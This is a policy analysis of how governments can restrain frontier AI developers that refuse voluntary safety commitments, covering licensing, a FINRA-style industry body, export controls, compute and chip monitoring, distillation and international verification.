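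An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress has to override the statute with a federal law (pre-emption), or a court has to strike it down. The White House asked Congress for such a law in March 2026, and in November Dario Amodei still described the question as hotly debated. He argued that a federal law should set minimum requirements that states can add to. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that passage with approval. The worst outcome for restraining a developer that refuses voluntary commitments would be a federal law that cancelled the states' rules without replacing them.

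Developers have a fair complaint about fifty different sets of rules, especially if some conflict. But New York copied most of California's law, which suggests that the states can reduce this problem without Congress.

### A trade body that nobody can refuse to join

An industry can also regulate itself through an association that the law requires every firm to join. A 1938 statute let American stockbrokers form a voluntary association with its own rules. Members had to treat outsiders like ordinary customers, so a broker who stayed out lost the discounts that brokers gave one another. Congress had authorised this discrimination, so it wasn't an illegal boycott. Some brokers stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to regulate them separately. In 1983 Congress ended that system and required them to join.

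The association's successor is FINRA, the model for the AI regulator that the White House considered in August 2026. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can bar people from the business. The SEC approves the rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily prevented FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't put a company out of business without government supervision.

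Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an equivalent of FINRA for AI. Such a body could hire people who understand frontier models and pay them more easily than a government agency can. It would restrain an unwilling developer only if the law made membership a condition of doing business, as it does for brokers with FINRA.

Supporters of the idea should also worry about who would fund an AI body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member brokerage firms, so no single one pays for most of its budget. An AI body might get most of its money from six or seven companies, which would also be the only ones it really needed to control.

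### How a licence works

Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. Unlike a negligence claim, it requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough before anyone gets hurt. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a system for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The proposal would control the release of models but not their training, and it sets out most of the steps needed for a licence.

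1. **Trigger.** A model needs approval if its training compute passes a threshold. Developers can estimate the figure in advance as roughly 6 × parameters × pieces of training text. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above California's line.
2. **Application.** The developer hands over its model and its own safety evidence.
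3. **Testing.** A government agency, or a private body that the government has authorised, tests the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
4. **Decision.** The government can block the model if the risks are unacceptable. Amodei would confine this power to the four dangers and add protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
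5. **Penalty.** A developer that releases a model without approval has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The threshold is easy to check but crude. A company can make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning or by training it on a stronger model's outputs, and the model may still fall below the threshold. A capability test would be more accurate, but the developer might not know it needed a licence until it had built the model.

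The stage at which a developer needs a licence also matters. A licence to release a model doesn't cover models kept for internal use, where automated AI research may become dangerous. For open weights, the authority has to decide before publication. Licensing the training run would deal with both problems, but officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

### The unwritten licence of June 2026

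President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models (Duque, 2026, *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*). The order gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on general sale for three days. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. It restored both models on 1 July.

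On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, as the government had requested, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. The company said publicly that this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". The Center usually opposes Trump, but a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, which is closer to the administration's politics, had already reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

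The episode is the clearest proof so far that a government can stop a frontier developer without its consent. One order, with no new statute, interrupted sales for 19 days. No pledge has had a comparable effect on a company that objected to it.

It was a poor licensing system, though. The government had not published what would trigger an order or what test a model had to pass, so developers could not know in advance what would make a model acceptable. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticised the June order for relying on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. With that much discretion, officials could be strict with a company they disliked and lenient with one that refused voluntary commitments but had friends in the White House. The order also hit Anthropic, which has signed more safety pledges than almost anyone.

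The legal basis for these duties is also limited. Export controls concern foreign access, so they are poorly suited to a model that a company uses only inside the United States. A general licensing system would probably need an act of Congress, because American courts expect clear authority for rules of such economic importance. Developers might also argue that a ban on publishing a model restricts their freedom of speech.

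### Amodei's principles and the charge of capture

In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles that act might contain: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a power to control the pace of frontier development. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, and the government could block risky training. This plan goes well beyond his June proposal, which concerned release. He still opposes a general pause.

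He also wants to keep negligence law alongside the new rules, so a company that complied with the statute could still be liable for failing to take reasonable care. In a negligence case, a jury can consider what a careful developer would have done last month, whereas a statute is out of date almost as soon as legislators finish it.

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term covers two worries. One is that established companies ask for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The other worry is that a regulator adopts the industry's views because it depends on the industry for information and its staff hope to work there.

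The first worry is serious if compliance has a large fixed cost. An evaluation programme that costs $50 million a year is trivial for a company with revenue of $25 billion and ruinous for one with $100 million. A high threshold solves most of this by exempting small companies, and any company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford to have the result tested. Embedded evaluators and a compulsory wait would also burden Anthropic at least as much as its rivals. But a wait would suit whichever company was ahead when it began, so Sacks is right that the details deserve suspicion. A proposal can still be good if it serves its author's interests, and whether these rules would make models safer is a separate question.

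Senators have proposed compulsory rules, but Congress hasn't adopted them. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have barred developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Mills describes another bill, introduced by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

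Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Their prospects may improve after that. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk. But Trump could veto a bill, and the timing is unpromising for one dated five days before the White House Accord, which was partly meant to make it unnecessary.

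### A developer that ignores the licence

A developer that refused to join a pledge might ignore a licence requirement too. Whether it would depends partly on the expected fine. If the authority catches an offender with probability p and fines it F, the fine deters only if p × F exceeds what the developer gains by going ahead. A single fine of $250,000 a day would be about 0.3% of OpenAI's recent daily revenue, so even a developer certain to be fined could treat it as a minor expense.

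Licensing is a strong restraint because a court can order an unlicensed developer to stop, and executives who disobey risk prison, which they can't treat as a business expense. A cloud company could also refuse to host an unlicensed model to avoid complicity in an offence. It wouldn't need to agree anything with its competitors, so it would have much less to fear from antitrust law. Banks and large customers would have the same reason to stay away. Licensing also provides a public decision about who is in breach, which a voluntary boycott lacks.

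Companies can still exploit delay and ambiguity. In 2024 xAI began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, without air-pollution permits. It maintained that temporary turbines didn't need them, which local campaigners disputed. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, after the site had been training models for about a year. The permit concerned pollution, but an AI licence would create the same incentive. When a few months' lead is worth billions, a developer may prefer to go ahead and argue later, because an authority finds it harder to close a running operation than to refuse it permission to start.

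A developer with offices, customers and data centres in the country could probably not openly refuse to follow licensing rules for long. Licensing is much weaker against a developer that trains in secret or abroad.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A developer can also complete the whole process and still release something dangerous. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

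The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, since it could never hire enough engineers to do everything itself. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing staff who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing had strong commercial reasons to make the changes look small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. It had the MAX certified as a variant of the 737, a 1960s design, which spared it some newer requirements. During development Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful, and officials who had assessed the earlier version did not learn of the change. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.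 A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

AI developers would face similar temptations. When asked about its upgraded Gemini 3 model, Google first cited tests of the older one. An authority that licensed models would need a firm rule for when an update counts as a new model. It would also depend on the developer for most of its information. Embedded evaluators might help, provided the authority employed them, since the inspectors embedded at Boeing worked for Boeing. AI licensing would also lack the decades of agreement on testing methods that the FAA had for aircraft.

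The FAA was slow to act even after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if its software wasn't fixed. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. China grounded the MAX before the United States did.

Once the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, however, Boeing had to comply. US airlines could not fly the plane for 20 months, and it returned to service only after Boeing redesigned MCAS and the FAA approved new pilot training. The authorities could enforce the grounding because they knew where every 737 MAX was and nobody could copy one.

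## Compute monitoring, export controls and developers abroad

An AI model is easy to copy, but the chips that train it are physical goods that a government can count and trace. Compute monitoring means tracking who holds or rents large amounts of compute, and what they use it for, to detect large training runs. It doesn't need the developer's consent, and it could reveal a project that the developer has kept secret. A licensing authority would need some such tool to find out who was training without a licence.

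Frontier training is hard to hide because it depends on a few suppliers, chiefly TSMC and ASML, and a lot of equipment. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it puts them in one large site or a few closely connected ones, which use as much electricity as a town. Data and algorithms are much harder to trace because anyone can copy a file and researchers can take ideas abroad undetected.

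### Following the chips

Nvidia knows which companies it supplies with chips, and server makers and distributors know where they deliver them. If the law required these sellers to report large sales, a government could list every company with enough chips for a frontier training run, including those that had signed no voluntary commitments. The list would not show how the chips were used; Meta, for example, uses them to choose which posts people see as well as to train models. The list would also go out of date whenever an owner resold or moved its chips without reporting it.

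Cloud companies can identify the developers that rent their chips, and they could check large customers as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites proposals that they should also keep records for the authorities and enforce the rules. A cloud company can often recognise a large training run without reading the customer's data, because thousands of chips exchange results almost continuously for weeks. These checks could expose a start-up that hides its plans, but they would not cover a developer that refuses to join and trains in its own data centres.

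Reporting thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations and California's 10²⁶, rely on developers to calculate and declare their own totals. Officials learn nothing from the thresholds alone about a developer that is prepared to break the law. Sales records make the thresholds more useful, because officials can ask a company that owns 30,000 chips but has declared no large model how it is using the chips.

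Electricity use provides an independent check. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a site with 29,000 chips needs about 40 megawatts. That is roughly the average consumption of 33,000 American homes, and a grid operator has to plan for a customer of that size. In July 2026 the US energy regulator ordered mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other "computational loads", according to Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) in *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*. The standards are meant to keep the grid stable, but they could also give officials a better idea of where the largest sites are. Power use alone doesn't show whether a site is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

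Only an inspection can establish what the chips have been used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that the developer give inspectors an account of its training runs that explains every fingerprint. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1% of them had worked on an undeclared run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of those. However, a developer that refuses to cooperate won't let inspectors in, so they need a court order or, abroad, a treaty. They can also sample only the chips they know about, so good sales records are essential.

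### Why a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023. The run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days, or some 29,000 chips for 100 days.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. The table shows what happens if the compute needed halves each year.

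| Years later | Operations for the same result | Chips for a 100-day run | Position relative to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | At California's line |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 14,500 | Below California's, above the EU's |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 | Below California's, above the EU's |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | Below California's, above the EU's |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | Below both |

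The compute needed may halve faster than once a year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the run would need 3,600 chips after two years. Newer chips are also more powerful, which would reduce the number further.

A fixed threshold is therefore good at catching the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but not those that follow. The leaders use more compute every year, so they stay above the threshold. A developer that refuses the commitments and is content to reach the same capability two years later may never cross it. An authority could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to watch many more companies, most of them harmless. The site with 1,800 chips would use about 2.5 megawatts, no more than a large hospital might.

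Compute monitoring is therefore mainly a way to gain time. In the example, a government that could see every site with more than 7,200 chips would have about two years in which few developers could secretly reproduce the capability. Companies and public authorities could use that time to prepare, as Anthropic intended with its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

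So far, governments have used the chip supply chain more to restrict exports than to monitor training. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent access to such chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

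A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

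With 760 chips, the training run in the example would take more than ten years. Two years later, when the same run would need a quarter of the compute, it would still take about two and a half years. The limit is therefore far too low for a developer to rent enough chips for a frontier training run, but it leaves room for smaller work.

The rule also covers linked data centres that operate as one, and chips whose owner starts serving a restricted customer after buying them. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Sellers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt from this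 requirement if they file monthly reports. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the remote-access limit.

Because a licence depends on what the seller knows, suppliers have a reason to question their customers. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The rule also includes contestable claims that some earlier arrangements were already unlawful, according to Morrison Foerster, so a cautious data centre operator may turn Chinese customers away before anyone sues.

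A developer's conduct, including whether it has signed a safety pledge, does not affect whether the rule applies to it. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek did not, yet both are subject to the same limit. American companies are not subject to it, even if they refuse pledges. A Chinese developer therefore gains nothing under this rule by accepting outside tests.

Export licences could give a developer abroad a reason to adopt safety measures. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The conditions include checks on customers and safeguards against remote access by others, according to Baker McKenzie. A government could add a safety framework or an outside evaluation to such conditions. But the developer would also have to believe that the government would keep allowing the sales if it complied.

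The best evidence that losing compute would slow a Chinese developer concerns Moonshot. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas compute. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Users would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as good as before.

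This is only a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in how people see the restrictions. Even if it is correct, the restrictions would cause delay but not necessarily greater care. A laboratory short of chips may save them for training and run fewer safety tests.

### Smuggling and location checks

Estimates of chip smuggling are old and span a very wide range. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they would be enough for nearly five runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, but smuggled chips are scattered among many owners. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That amount would buy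 a few thousand chips at most.

Some chips may have reached Chinese companies without being smuggled across a border. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce its predecessor's worldwide licensing rule. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies then bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the necessary licences. A year after that announcement, BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies headquartered in China had needed licences all along, wherever the chips went. Nobody has established how many chips were exported in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

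The quality of sellers' records depends on how willing the sellers are to ask questions. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Stan reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Information has linked that relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That figure measures sales, not smuggling, but it suggests how much a seller can earn by not looking closely.

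A chip whose location can be checked remotely would reduce the need to trust the seller. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that no other chip can produce. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also delay replies from a nearby chip, but officials could investigate a chip whose replies are always slow.

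The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would allow this method, company declarations or on-site audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster said they never put this in writing.

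The bill has weaknesses. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that these need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. The committee's text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement.

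On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that one of them would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law, but Congress still had to vote on the bill.

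Location checks would help against a foreign developer that obtained its chips illegally. They would add almost nothing to what the authorities know about a domestic developer that refuses to join the commitments, because its chips are where they are supposed to be.

### What chip records miss

A developer can get some of the benefit of a huge training run without carrying one out, by training its model on a stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. The weaker model learns from finished answers, so training it can take much less compute, and a record of its developer's chips won't show the compute that went into the stronger model.

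On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The owner of the stronger model can detect distillation more easily than a chip inspector can, because it can look for accounts that request unusually many answers.

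Distillation requires a stronger model for the weaker one to learn from, so a developer that mainly copies will slow down if the leaders do. That weakens the argument that a pause among signatories would let a refuser take the lead, at least where the refuser can't advance the frontier through its own research.

A developer can also keep a training run small enough to escape notice by starting from an existing model, or by letting a modest one spend longer on each answer. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. On the earlier assumptions, 10²⁴ operations take about 290 chips for 100 days, and no authority could realistically monitor every group of chips that size. Making many attempts takes more computation per answer, though, so a cloud company might notice the model in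 use even if nobody noticed its training.

Open weights are the most serious gap. Once a developer has published them, other people can run the model without training anything, and one or two servers may be enough for a model with a trillion parameters. The November export rule doesn't address this. It formally removed the Biden administration's classification for model weights, which had never applied to published weights.

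In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If the same gap held for dangerous abilities, a closed developer that restricted a risky model would have about three months before anyone could download a comparable one.

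The gap may be wider in the areas that matter most. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap to their best models is larger than the gap to the best public one. Even so, a few months is much less than the two years in the chip example. That example assumes that every developer has to train its own model, but once one developer publishes its weights, others can use them without doing the training. Compute monitoring can therefore do the most good before publication, by identifying who is about to have a model worth worrying about.

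### Controlling models in use

In a paper published in September 2026, Ansari examines what authorities could do at inference, when people run a trained model. The paper lists 20 mechanisms, including identity checks on users, filters on answers and an off switch. Ansari checked the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and found the technical basis for 15 of the mechanisms in commercial use.

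The paper then considers four scenarios that differ in who has authority. In each, Ansari rates a mechanism as a lever if it would be central, supporting or irrelevant if it would do less, and blocked if the scenario rules it out.

| Who has authority | Levers | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and model marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| One country's regulator | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
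| Several countries together | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry by itself | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Industry self-regulation is the weakest of the four. Companies can formally commit to what they already do, which is why so many mechanisms count as supporting. But they can't compel a company that stays out or someone who modifies open weights. Their one means of influence is to let others read a model's written reasoning, which requires no law. Ansari considers this an adequate defence only against users of low or medium capability.

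The blocked mechanisms are technical proofs of which model a provider is running and how. An independent body must vouch for these proofs, and Ansari defines self-regulation as having no such body, so part of the result follows from the definition. The White House Accord promises an outside auditor, so this scenario may not apply to it. Even if all three blocked mechanisms became levers, industry would have only four, one fewer than a group of countries has.

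These ratings are judgements about what could work and do not measure what has worked. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings of technical readiness and agreed exactly on five, but nobody else checked the ratings in the table. The evidence from providers dates from May 2026 and leaves out models that people run on their own machines. Counting levers also gives each one equal weight. Cloud platforms score highest, but several of them compete with the developers they would be policing.

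The paper rates each mechanism against different opponents. Across three levels of capability, 45 of the 60 ratings for an uncooperative developer are "not applicable", because the developer finishes its work before inference begins. It rates no mechanism as adequate against a state-level operator running a model on its own equipment. Inference controls can supplement controls on chips but can't replace them.

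### Developers beyond a state's reach

No American court can close a laboratory that has its chips, staff and customers in China. The Chinese government could, but it would probably want proof that American developers had accepted the same limit. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes starting with evaluators embedded in each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He considers the embedded evaluators the key to verification.

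Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to give people chosen by the other an employee's access to their best laboratories, so an agreement might have to start with buildings and chips. Each government could declare its large data centres, let inspectors count the chips and test a random sample for undeclared training, and use satellites and other intelligence to look for sites the other had not declared. If one side cheated or shut the inspectors out, the other could resume the work it had paused. This would be a conditional commitment like those in companies' safety frameworks, except that each party could check whether the condition still held.

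The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows why checking compliance matters. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

India is a closer parallel to a developer that never joined. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear sales. India did not test again until 1998, and in 2008 the group exempted it from an important restriction on civilian trade, although it had still not signed the treaty. The export controls didn't stop India's nuclear programme. They probably slowed it, though India also had political reasons to wait.

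American and Chinese officials talked about AI in 2026, but the talks made public seem to have been mostly about access to technology. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. That month Beijing also denounced the plan to add three chip controls to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). When President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The two governments had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no means of verification.

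Export controls could help or hinder a wider agreement. The United States could offer access to chips in exchange for inspections. But China may conclude that the controls are meant to keep it behind regardless of what its developers do about safety, and the November rule gives it some grounds for thinking so.

### Privacy, concentrated power and cost

Monitoring what people ask a model reveals a great deal about their private lives, and Ansari compares it to communications surveillance. Counting chips in a data centre is much less intrusive, which is a good reason to put controls on large training runs before controls on individual users, even though controls on training runs miss more. Location checks fall somewhere in between. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any such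 features, but the dispute showed that a safety feature can look like a foreign government's back door.

A government that knows where every large cluster is and can cut off the supply of chips can also use that power against companies it dislikes. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly officials can use export controls against a domestic developer. Companies in Brazil or Malaysia may now have to wait for US permission to buy equipment for uses that have nothing to do with China. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a high threshold would reduce the risk of abuse, but they would do less for countries that have no say in the rules.

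Chip sellers and data centres bear the direct costs of investigating customers, filing reports and giving up some sales, and can probably afford them. The larger drawback is that every new restriction gives China another reason to replace American chips with its own. If it succeeds in making enough of them, only its own government will be able to count them. A developer that trains on Huawei's chips doesn't appear in Nvidia's sales records, and the US can't use an export licence to impose conditions on it.
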